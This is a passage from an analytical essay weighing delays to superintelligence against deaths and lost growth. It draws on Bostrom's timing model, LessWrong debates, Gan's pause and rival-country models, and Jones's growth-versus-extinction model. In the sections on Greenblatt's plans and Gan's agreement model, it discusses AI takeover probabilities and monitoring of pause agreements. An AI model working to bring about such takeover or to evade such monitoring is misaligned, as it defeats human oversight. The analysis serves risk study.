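If the burst is real, it can make sense to try to reach it sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk from launching now would be 50%, and safety research before the system exists lowers the risk by only 5% a year. If people could choose when to get the system, their best option would be to get it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. If the risk started at 80%, the best launch date would be 2.2 years after the system's normal arrival date.

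Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then take care before putting it into full use. This is an argument against pausing early, but he doesn't say how to tell when it is time to slow down. Someone who agrees with Amodei that today's models are already worth studying could accept the advice and still want to slow down now.

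People could also use tests to decide when to launch. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by another 20%. People launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly increases the risk. A fixed pause can't be adjusted in response to test results, but the benefit of testing disappears if companies or governments launch regardless of those results.

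All this assumes that someone can choose the date and carry out the pause well. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How soon could the cures arrive?

In every version of the model, the death rate drops on the day of a successful launch. But Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Drugs designed by a superintelligence would have to go through the same stages.

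The covid vaccines show how quickly a vaccine can be developed and authorized in an emergency. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. It was a favourable case, because so many people were catching the disease that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups.

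The length of a trial depends on what the drug does. Researchers might give an anti-ageing drug to 5,000 people aged about 70 and compare them with 5,000 similar people who don't take it. Normally, 2% of each group would die each year. If the drug halved the death rate, a single year would be enough to show that it worked, with about 50 deaths among the people who took it and 100 among the rest. But if the drug helped only people who started taking it at 40, researchers might have to wait decades for the evidence.

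Even optimists such as Amodei and Piper expect the cures to take years, but slow cures have little effect on Bostrom's result in the basic example. If death rates fell only ten years after launch, the best wait would grow by about a month. Postponing the launch by a year postpones the cures by a year, whether they take one year to arrive or ten, so about as many people miss them either way. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait rises more, from 11.3 to 14.6 years, because a catastrophe would happen at once while the benefits would come much later.

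The gap does affect which patients a delay would harm. If the cures take ten years, most people dying today would not live to receive them even after an immediate launch. The very old and the terminally ill make the most moving case for speed, but would be among the least likely to benefit. Those who would die because of a delay would mostly be people who fell ill a decade later.

Medical advances during the wait would also reduce the number of deaths. A LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom worked through eight scenarios for safety research but never estimated the chance of achieving long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could change the answer. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive would live to see the launch.

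In the example with the 1.3-year pause, he tries an extreme version of this by assuming the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists. The best pause then grows to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discount the future at half the usual rate.

Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow. He thinks there is some chance that existing methods of preserving the dead for later revival work, but hardly anyone uses them. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up anti-ageing research, and sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible. He apologized for offering "nothing numerical". Leaving these possibilities out biases the model towards an early launch, because people would lose less by waiting if they had any chance of living longer without superintelligence. But new anti-ageing drugs would need trials too, so they might not save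 many lives during a pause of a few years.

### Would people accept the operation?

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader objected that the go/no-go calculation behind the 97% result would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The arithmetic is right, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than the 40 years expected without a launch. The reader considered the gamble even worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

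Bostrom answered that he had shown only that life expectancy rises at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include risk aversion and other complications. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that many would object to such an unequal outcome even if everyone had started with the same chance.

These replies address the 97% figure, but in the later models the best launch date still comes while the risk is high. In the reader's example from the basic timing model, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best launch date comes when the risk is still 32%, even though waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero. The date is so early because the model counts the deaths during those decades but places no value on humanity's survival beyond the people now alive.

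Bostrom's earlier work centred on future people, but he deliberately left them out of this analysis and said he might examine their interests separately. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this made the results nearly worthless as a guide to policy. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard counting only people alive today as the whole truth about ethics, but that it matches how governments act more closely than equal concern for all possible future people does. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste.

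Both have a point, since governments clearly favour the living but can also care whether anyone comes after them. Even a little concern for later generations changes the results considerably. One reader recalculated the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every launch in Bostrom's basic table came at least four years later.

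AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the harbor slogan without the assumptions behind them. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized the argument in *Import AI 445* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark mentioned that a pause near the end might make sense, but the headline omits the condition that only people alive today count.

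In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint more angrily. He says Bostrom has long influenced his thinking, but accuses Bostrom of recommending recklessness while leaving himself a way to deny it. Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view, but Häggström thinks he is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first. The critique's title exaggerates Bostrom's position, since many of his results favor waiting several years.

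Häggström also objects that the model measures length and quality of life but leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 to live to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion that surveys could test. Barnett cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This is some evidence against the idea that most people put humanity's long future first, but it doesn't show how much risk they would take for a longer life.

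Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had answered a similar criticism from Kulveit by pointing out that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want an analysis of the risks. Bostrom also expects that the people who decide about superintelligence will not be those with the best claim to do so. If he is right, his calculations are more likely to inform those people than the public whose consent Häggström wants.

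## How much risk a delay would remove

Bostrom's model gives a launch date only after someone has guessed how fast the risk falls. A proposed delay is easier to judge by its break-even risk reduction, which is how much the risk would have to fall during a year of waiting to make up for that year's deaths.

### The break-even calculation

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Superintelligence would have saved only some of them, and only if its launch went well. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay therefore costs this share of the population:

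yearly death rate × share of deaths prevented × chance that the launch goes well

A catastrophe would kill everyone, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves an expected 1% of the population. The delay breaks even if it lowers that probability by one percentage point for each 1% of the population who die because of the delay.

Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. To break even, each year of delay would have to reduce that chance by 0.76% × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.34 percentage points, which is equivalent to 28 million lives. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required reduction falls to about 0.07 points a year.

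This calculation treats every death as an equal loss. That is reasonable if superintelligence would let everyone live for centuries. If it only cured today's diseases, the mostly elderly people it saved might gain ten years each, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. The first break-even would then fall to about 0.09 points.

If a safe superintelligence would also end the non-AI existential risks, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year, the two break-even figures rise to about 0.43 and 0.16 percentage points. Giving weight to future generations lowers them, almost to zero under Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste.

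A delay also can't remove more risk than there is. One critic of pausing imagined a 2% risk that a ten-year pause would cut to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die during those ten years, so the pause fails the test badly. The critic thought that even a two-year pause with the same benefit would fail. But this assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died. If it would have saved half of them, about 0.75% of the population would die because of the two-year pause. That is less than the one percentage point of risk removed, so the pause would pass.

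### The rates people have named

Few people have said what rate they would accept, but several did in May 2025, in the LessWrong comments on *Winning the power to lose* (Grace 2025). Grace had argued that the stakes put most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from not being dead. Barnett replied that people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how bad it would be to let their ageing parents die while they waited. Other readers then tried to quantify the tradeoff.

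| Who | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Equivalent in lives | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs | 1 point | 82 million | Equal concern for everyone alive, none for future people |
| Barnett | Closer to 1 point than 0.1 | Up to about 82 million | Common sense |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.1 points | 8.2 million | His overall view, including outside shocks |
| Oliver Habryka | 0.01 points | 820,000 | What society would accept |
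| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.002 points | 164,000 | His own values, if deaths are the only cost |

Riggs rounded the yearly death rate up to 1% and assumed that AI would have saved everyone. He added that someone who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a delay that removed only 0.1 points of risk, or possibly even 0.02, because few children die in any given year.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave two very different figures because he was estimating different things. For the higher one, he assumed that the US government was already acting strongly against the danger, and guessed that each year had about a 1% chance of a shock, such as a war or pandemic, after which someone might build powerful AI under worse conditions. Without those shocks, his figure fell to 0.002 percentage points. Since he put yearly deaths at about 0.7% of the population,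 the lower figure implies that he considers extinction roughly 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, presumably because of the generations that would never exist.

Habryka doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get powerful AI a year sooner. Once Greenblatt explained that his figure included outside shocks, Habryka agreed that the figure made sense. Greenblatt was less sure that governments would refuse such a risk, since they seem to tolerate nuclear risks they could reduce. He also suspected that people would feel differently about adding 0.1% of risk to gain a year than about giving up a year to remove that much risk.

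Barnett judged what common sense holds by how people behave. Societies spend far more on medicine than on preventing extinction, and he thought high government debt and falling birth rates also showed little concern for the distant future. Greenblatt objected that, by the same test, people hardly care about ageing, since they spend even less trying to stop it. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine keeps older people alive, and Greenblatt partly conceded the point.

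Spending on preventing extinction is a poor guide to how many deaths people would accept to avoid it. They may spend little because they think extinction is unlikely or because they don't know what would help.

### Does the gamble repeat?

Habryka's later, stronger objection to the one-point rule was that a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would have a 37% chance of surviving a century.

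Another participant replied that humanity takes this gamble only once. After superintelligence arrives, humanity will probably not face another choice between its survival and much longer lives, so the risks don't accumulate year after year.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the single gamble can still be large. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Each year of waiting removes more than one point until the risk reaches 10%, so people who follow the one-point rule would launch at 10%. With a break-even of 0.34 points, they would wait until the risk reached about 3.4%.

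The same participant thought the choice of rate mattered less in practice than it seemed. Given their estimates of the danger, even the one-point rule would probably justify delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years. They saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much as the rule recommends.

### What would the extra time buy?

Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. He doubts that a one-year pause would noticeably reduce it, because he thinks safety research depends on feedback from systems in real use. He has similar doubts about longer, well-timed delays, but admits he has not argued for this in detail.

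Greenblatt guessed that a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily halve the risk. He would start it when AI systems could do all the safety research themselves, and would stop only the growth of their general capabilities. People could keep finding new uses for existing systems, so some medical progress would continue.

If a five-year pause halved a 40% risk, it would remove four percentage points per year of delay. If the risk started at 10%, it would remove one point a year, and at Barnett's 4%, 0.4 points. Even 0.4 points is slightly above the break-even point if AI would prevent half of all deaths. So Barnett's low estimate of the risk isn't enough to rule out such a pause. His case also depends on the pause less than halving the risk, or on AI preventing more than about 55% of deaths.

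Later that year, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) set out how much time different levels of political will might provide. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team does the work with little support from its company.

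Estimates in a discussion of these plans put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 13% under B, 20% under C and 45% under D. Using the midpoint of each plan's range of delay, going from Plan C to Plan B adds about a year and a half and removes seven points of risk, or almost five points a year. Going from B to A adds eight years and removes six points, or 0.75 a year. That rate is above a break-even of 0.34 points a year but would not meet the one-point rule. Some of the difference in risk between plans probably comes from better cooperation and larger budgets, so these figures overstate the effect of time alone.

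### When a pause helps and when it hurts

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the effect of a pause. The model runs from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this transition would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, progress speeds up so much that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

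A model may cause a catastrophe at any time while people are running it, so the risk grows with every month of use. Training a stronger model is also risky, because nobody knows its properties in advance. Slowing down adds months of use and leaves the risk from training unchanged, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make later models safer. Gan assumed that an ordinary month of safety research removes 8.3% of the risk from every later model.

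The benefit of pausing for a month is then roughly

(safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of keeping the current model running

A pause helps a great deal at the start, when the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger is still ahead. If developers pause capability research for a year and use its computing power for safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and there is little left to protect. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk.

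A fall of 60 percentage points in one year is far above any break-even in this debate. But the 8.3% is an assumption. Gan chose it to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40%, so the model's result largely follows from that guess.

Under the formula, if the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the same year-long pause would cut it to about 1.2%. For the pause to remove only 0.34 percentage points, safety research would have to be roughly a fortieth as productive as Gan assumes.

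If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could be harmful. One rule in the model limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. Under that assumption, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers work with models almost two years out of date would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the time this adds comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

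In Gan's main scenario, it is best to pause at the start, while Bostrom advises developers to build the system first and pause just before launch. Waiting is clearly better in Gan's model only if stronger systems make safety research much more productive and half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful. The best pause then starts after nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Gan and Bostrom disagree less than it seems, because Gan's model starts with an AI that can already do a software engineer's whole job.

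### The compute overhang

Chip factories may keep running during a pause on AI research. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so developers who stop for a year have four times as much when they resume. That doubles the speed of their research. A year's pause at the start therefore delays the final system by only about five months.

Whether the faster catch-up is dangerous depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from running risky models month after month, a faster catch-up reduces it by shortening that period. This is why, in Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. The same pause raises the probability if it starts after about month 13.

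If each jump in capability brings its own danger, the effect of a delay depends on whether larger jumps in less time are disproportionately risky, as they might be if testers couldn't keep up. Gan assumes that this danger rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the catch-up could undo the benefit of the pause. The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also lists such a hardware overhang among the factors that could make AI more dangerous after a delay.

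Regulators could prevent the jump by limiting research after the pause as well, but only if the rules stay in force once the pause ends. In Gan's model, developers who resume after a year can match their original pace with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research or serving customers. The overhang would also be smaller if a pause ended the investment boom, as wolajacy expects, because companies would then buy fewer chips.

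### When a rival keeps going

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country six months behind the leader. This country progresses partly by copying the leader, so when the leader stops, it gradually runs out of things to copy and needs a year to catch up. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader pauses alone for a year and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A joint pause of one year lowers it to 27%, two years to 7% and three years to 2.3%.

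These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the slower country keeps going and remains dangerous, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%. A one-year pause by the leader alone leaves 94%, compared with 99% for a race. These estimates therefore depend heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect the world from the other, and the model doesn't include how it would do so.

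Some rules that make the leader safer also make the world more dangerous. One version of a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own catastrophe probability from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This happens because the limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives a less careful rival time to catch up.

Growing computing power also makes a joint pause harder to maintain. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to overtake the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less time to react, so inspections have to become more thorough. In Gan's main example, the monitoring stops being worth its cost to the two countries after 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring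 extends it to 31.8.

Gan invented the values that the two governments place on survival and power, so these dates are only illustrations. The main example also uses milder risks than the rest of the model. With the risks used elsewhere in the model, the agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. Before month 6, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting even if the other side cheated, so its threat to resume development would not deter cheating.

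Competition between companies can produce a similar reversal. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Limiting resources would therefore delay the expected arrival, but it could raise the risk at launch.

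### Could faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives a more general argument against delay. The world already has dangerous technologies. If the yearly danger depends on the current level of technology, each level adds its yearly danger multiplied by the years spent there. A stage with a 0.1% yearly risk adds about 5% if it lasts 50 years, but about 2.5% if it lasts 25. A civilization that stopped at that level forever would eventually be destroyed.

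Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth can also bring better protection sooner. In a later version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

This is a good objection to stopping technology permanently, but it applies less to pausing AI for a few years. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner specify that the argument concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which technology advances in all sectors. Slowing AI while vaccines and other protective technologies continue to improve is a different policy.

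The result also changes if the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from living with it afterward. One example from the paper is building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. If the danger is proportional to the speed of progress, changing the speed doesn't directly change the total risk. If the danger rises more than proportionally with speed, going faster may be more dangerous, although growth could still help indirectly by making people more willing to pay for safety.

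They also show that acceleration can raise total risk when protection improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. Safety advocates think something like this is true of AI, because some research and testing take time. If Barnett is right that protection comes mainly from using the technology, a pause would also delay protection.

McAleese's rule follows from the same comparison. Delay tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to the other risks that superintelligence could reduce, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

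### Anthropic's six weeks

The delays companies have adopted are much shorter than the pauses in these models. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay did not stop the company's other research, and the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it holds back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland adds that the group thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research could have a larger effect because it applies to each new model. The group estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

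A delay of two and a half days would have to remove very little risk to break even. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths but carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the delay held back its cures by the same two and a half days, the expected loss would be about 190,000 lives. To offset that loss, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 43,000.

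The safety benefit could be larger than you'd expect from a delay of a few days, because Anthropic can spend the full six weeks making its next model safer. But if its competitors don't wait, they could still cause a catastrophe with their own models.

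## What safety rules cost in money and growth

Complying with safety rules can cost developers money, and if the rules slow development, everyone waits longer for any income that better AI would bring. A pause requires little paperwork but postpones whatever growth developers' next models would have produced.

### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander estimated that complying with safety rules would cost AI developers 1% to 2% of what they spend on training. On Astral Codex Ten, he started from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same work itself. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6. At $25 billion, testing would add 0.1% to the cost.

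He then asked people at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, which gives 1%. The other 1% is for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which he expected advocates to ask for next. He didn't know the details of these measures and guessed that they would cost about the same.

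Only the thousandth comes from budgets, and Alexander estimated those himself. The tenfold increase comes from a few unnamed insiders. Their employers would have to obey the rules, so they have little reason to understate the burden, but people who talk to Alexander about safety may also be unusually sympathetic to it.

The percentage also depends on the size of the training run. Testing for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same however much a developer spent on training, so $25 million is 0.1% of a $25 billion run but 5% of a $500 million one. Alexander's estimate therefore applies best to the largest companies.

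Alexander doesn't think all AI regulation is this cheap. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which targets discrimination rather than catastrophe, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to assess its effects every year. He expects such a law to scare small organizations away from using AI at all, a loss that can't be measured as a share of training costs.

### Does safety work slow everything else?

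Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argues that a company can't buy safety work as a separate item. Engineers have to wait for reviews, managers have to coordinate more people, and the whole organization tries out new ideas more slowly. His example is Facebook's legal department, which he put at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees. He thinks the department slows the business by far more than its 2.5% share of the staff, though he allows that it may also prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

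When a reader was astonished that Facebook had 2,000 lawyers, Krishnan said he had pieced the number together and that it probably included other staff. The example shows how a small department could have a large effect, but he doesn't measure it.

Alexander replied in the comments that he had already counted this friction. He had raised his estimate tenfold for "complexity, personnel, and delay", so raising it again for coordination would count the same thing twice. Krishnan answered that he was happy to accept 1% to 2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he objected to treating friction as a tax because he saw it as a limit on how fast an organization can move.

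The difference matters most for rules that make developers wait. If a company releases a new model every six months, one percent of that cycle is less than two days. If a regulator took 30 days to approve each model, the cycle would be about a sixth longer, even if the application cost almost nothing. Alexander's estimate therefore can't be applied to licensing, or to the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants before companies use a new model to improve the next one. It fits disclosure laws better. Under New York's law, a developer may publish its safety report on the day it releases the model.

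The evidence so far supports Alexander's view on disclosure. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Amodei thinks AI has improved much faster since about that summer. Nobody knows how fast it would have improved without the law, but the speedup he describes would be hard to explain if the law had severely held back the companies.

The law may cost little partly because it requires little. A reader of Krishnan's post remarked that the leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, and Krishnan had noted their heavy spending on evaluations. This reduces the law's benefit as well as its cost. A law that requires what companies already do can stop them from abandoning those practices later and can bring the least careful company up to the standard of the others, but it won't make the most careful one safer.

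Krishnan also fears that rules only grow, as he thinks they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Alexander thinks aviation shows that governments overreact after a disaster, so a cheap rule that makes a small AI disaster less likely could spare the industry much harsher rules later.

### What officials estimated

The most detailed official estimate is for a different kind of rule, the European Union's AI Act. As the European Commission proposed it in 2021, the act placed its main duties on "high-risk" applications, such as software that grades students or decides who gets into a school. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying compliance could add another 2–5%. For a single application,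 the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification €3,000 to €7,500. These percentages assume that an average system costs about €170,000 to build, so they can't be applied to a training run that costs billions.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. Both estimates drew on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains how the larger figure arose. The study found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a system, and the Center apparently applied this to all AI investment in Europe. But the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work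 already.

Correcting only the number of systems lowers the estimate from €10.9 billion to about €1.1 billion a year, still more than twice the Commission's upper figure. The remaining gap depends mainly on how much of the work companies would have done anyway.

Some small companies would also bear a heavier burden than the average. A company that makes a high-risk product needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking its work, and for a small company this could cost more than the product. CEPS estimated that building such a system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year.

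Nobody could check the 2021 forecast of compliance costs for 2025 against real costs, because the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force that year. The forecast assumed that companies would know how to meet those duties. In a 2025 proposal to amend the law, the European Commission warned that late technical standards and slow appointment of authorities "risk significantly increasing the compliance costs".

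American officials have mostly estimated what frontier AI laws cost the government. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that California's Department of Justice would need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning the public computing cluster proposed in the bill would cost another $2.5 million. The committee, whose job was to protect the state budget, gave no figure for developers' costs.

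Three weeks later, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated these numbers, although amendments had by then moved incident reports from the Department of Justice to the state's emergency office. The amendments had also dropped the yearly outside audits that an earlier version would have introduced in 2030. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told lawmakers that the bill's demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The group acknowledged a cost and called it small without estimating it, though the claim is plausible for a disclosure law.

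The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* makes large developers share the running costs of a new oversight office but sets no amount. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, enforcement doesn't begin until January 2027, so there is no record of compliance to examine.

A proposed California ballot measure would have gone much further than either law by creating a commission with the power to delay some increases in an AI system's capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would pay through fees and penalties. The yearly charge could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue in California. The office called it "uncertain" whether companies would move research elsewhere or invest less, and it did not estimate the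 cost of the delays the commission could impose.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

To estimate what a delay would cost in income, someone has to assume how much income AI would bring. The economist Charles Jones has gone further and asked how much risk of extinction that income would be worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services, by about 10%, compared with the 2% a year at which American incomes have grown for 150 years. Each year also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. If the growth rate is g, the yearly risk is δ and the society runs the AI for T years, then

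consumption = today's consumption × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Jones keeps the mathematics simple by assuming that all the growth and all the danger happen at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

The society should keep running the AI as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American regulators' usual figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With growth of 10%, starting the AI makes sense only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. At a risk of 2%, the society should never switch it on.

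At a risk of 1%, it should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

When γ is 1, v rises very slowly as people get richer. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7 × consumption − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. The technology and the yearly danger are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from γ.

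This happens because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, life today scores 6 on Jones's scale, and a life of infinite wealth would score 7, only a sixth higher. A person who already values being alive shouldn't risk much for that gain.

The same reasoning implies that poorer people should accept more risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and should want to start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. A delay that a comfortable American would hardly notice could be a serious loss to people in poor countries, if the growth reached them.

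Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and the 10% annual growth rate is also an assumption. The model can show which assumptions matter, but not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. He works out the highest chance of extinction at which adopting it would still be better than never adopting it. He also lets AI halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

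| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite income | Infinite income, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling the length of life raises the acceptable risk far more than going from 10% growth to infinite income does. Extra income is worth less as people get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in this way. Jones writes that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units".

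Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the 1% death rate, so a benefit is worth 2% less for each year it is delayed. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. For that gain, people should accept a risk of up to 25%, even if they never get any richer.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. This seems to reverse Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste because the two address different choices. Bostrom compares a launch now with a safer launch later, whereas in Jones's model a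 society that refuses the gamble never gets the longer lives.

Few advocates propose never building superintelligence, so the high percentages in the table aren't evidence against a temporary pause. Jones writes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden extended the model to allow for this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. Houlden later found an error in the calculation of the best pauses, and the corrected results include pauses in some cases where the original results did not.

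### The income lost in a year

Jones doesn't calculate the cost of a one-year delay, but his assumptions are enough to do so. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, starting a year late would leave people about 8% poorer at every later date than without the delay. Their incomes would still grow 10% a year, though, and would reach any given level about ten months later.

With γ at 2, this loss is about 0.2% of the total value of the future in Jones's model. To make up for it, a year's delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. If every doubling of income counted equally, the delay would have to lower it by about 0.7 points. Both figures are upper limits, because people also get a year of ordinary life before they face the gamble. Deaths during the delay are an additional loss. In the earlier example where superintelligence would prevent half of all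 deaths, making up for them required a reduction of 0.34 points, so at the values of γ most economists use, the lost income matters less than the lost lives.

### How much is safety worth?

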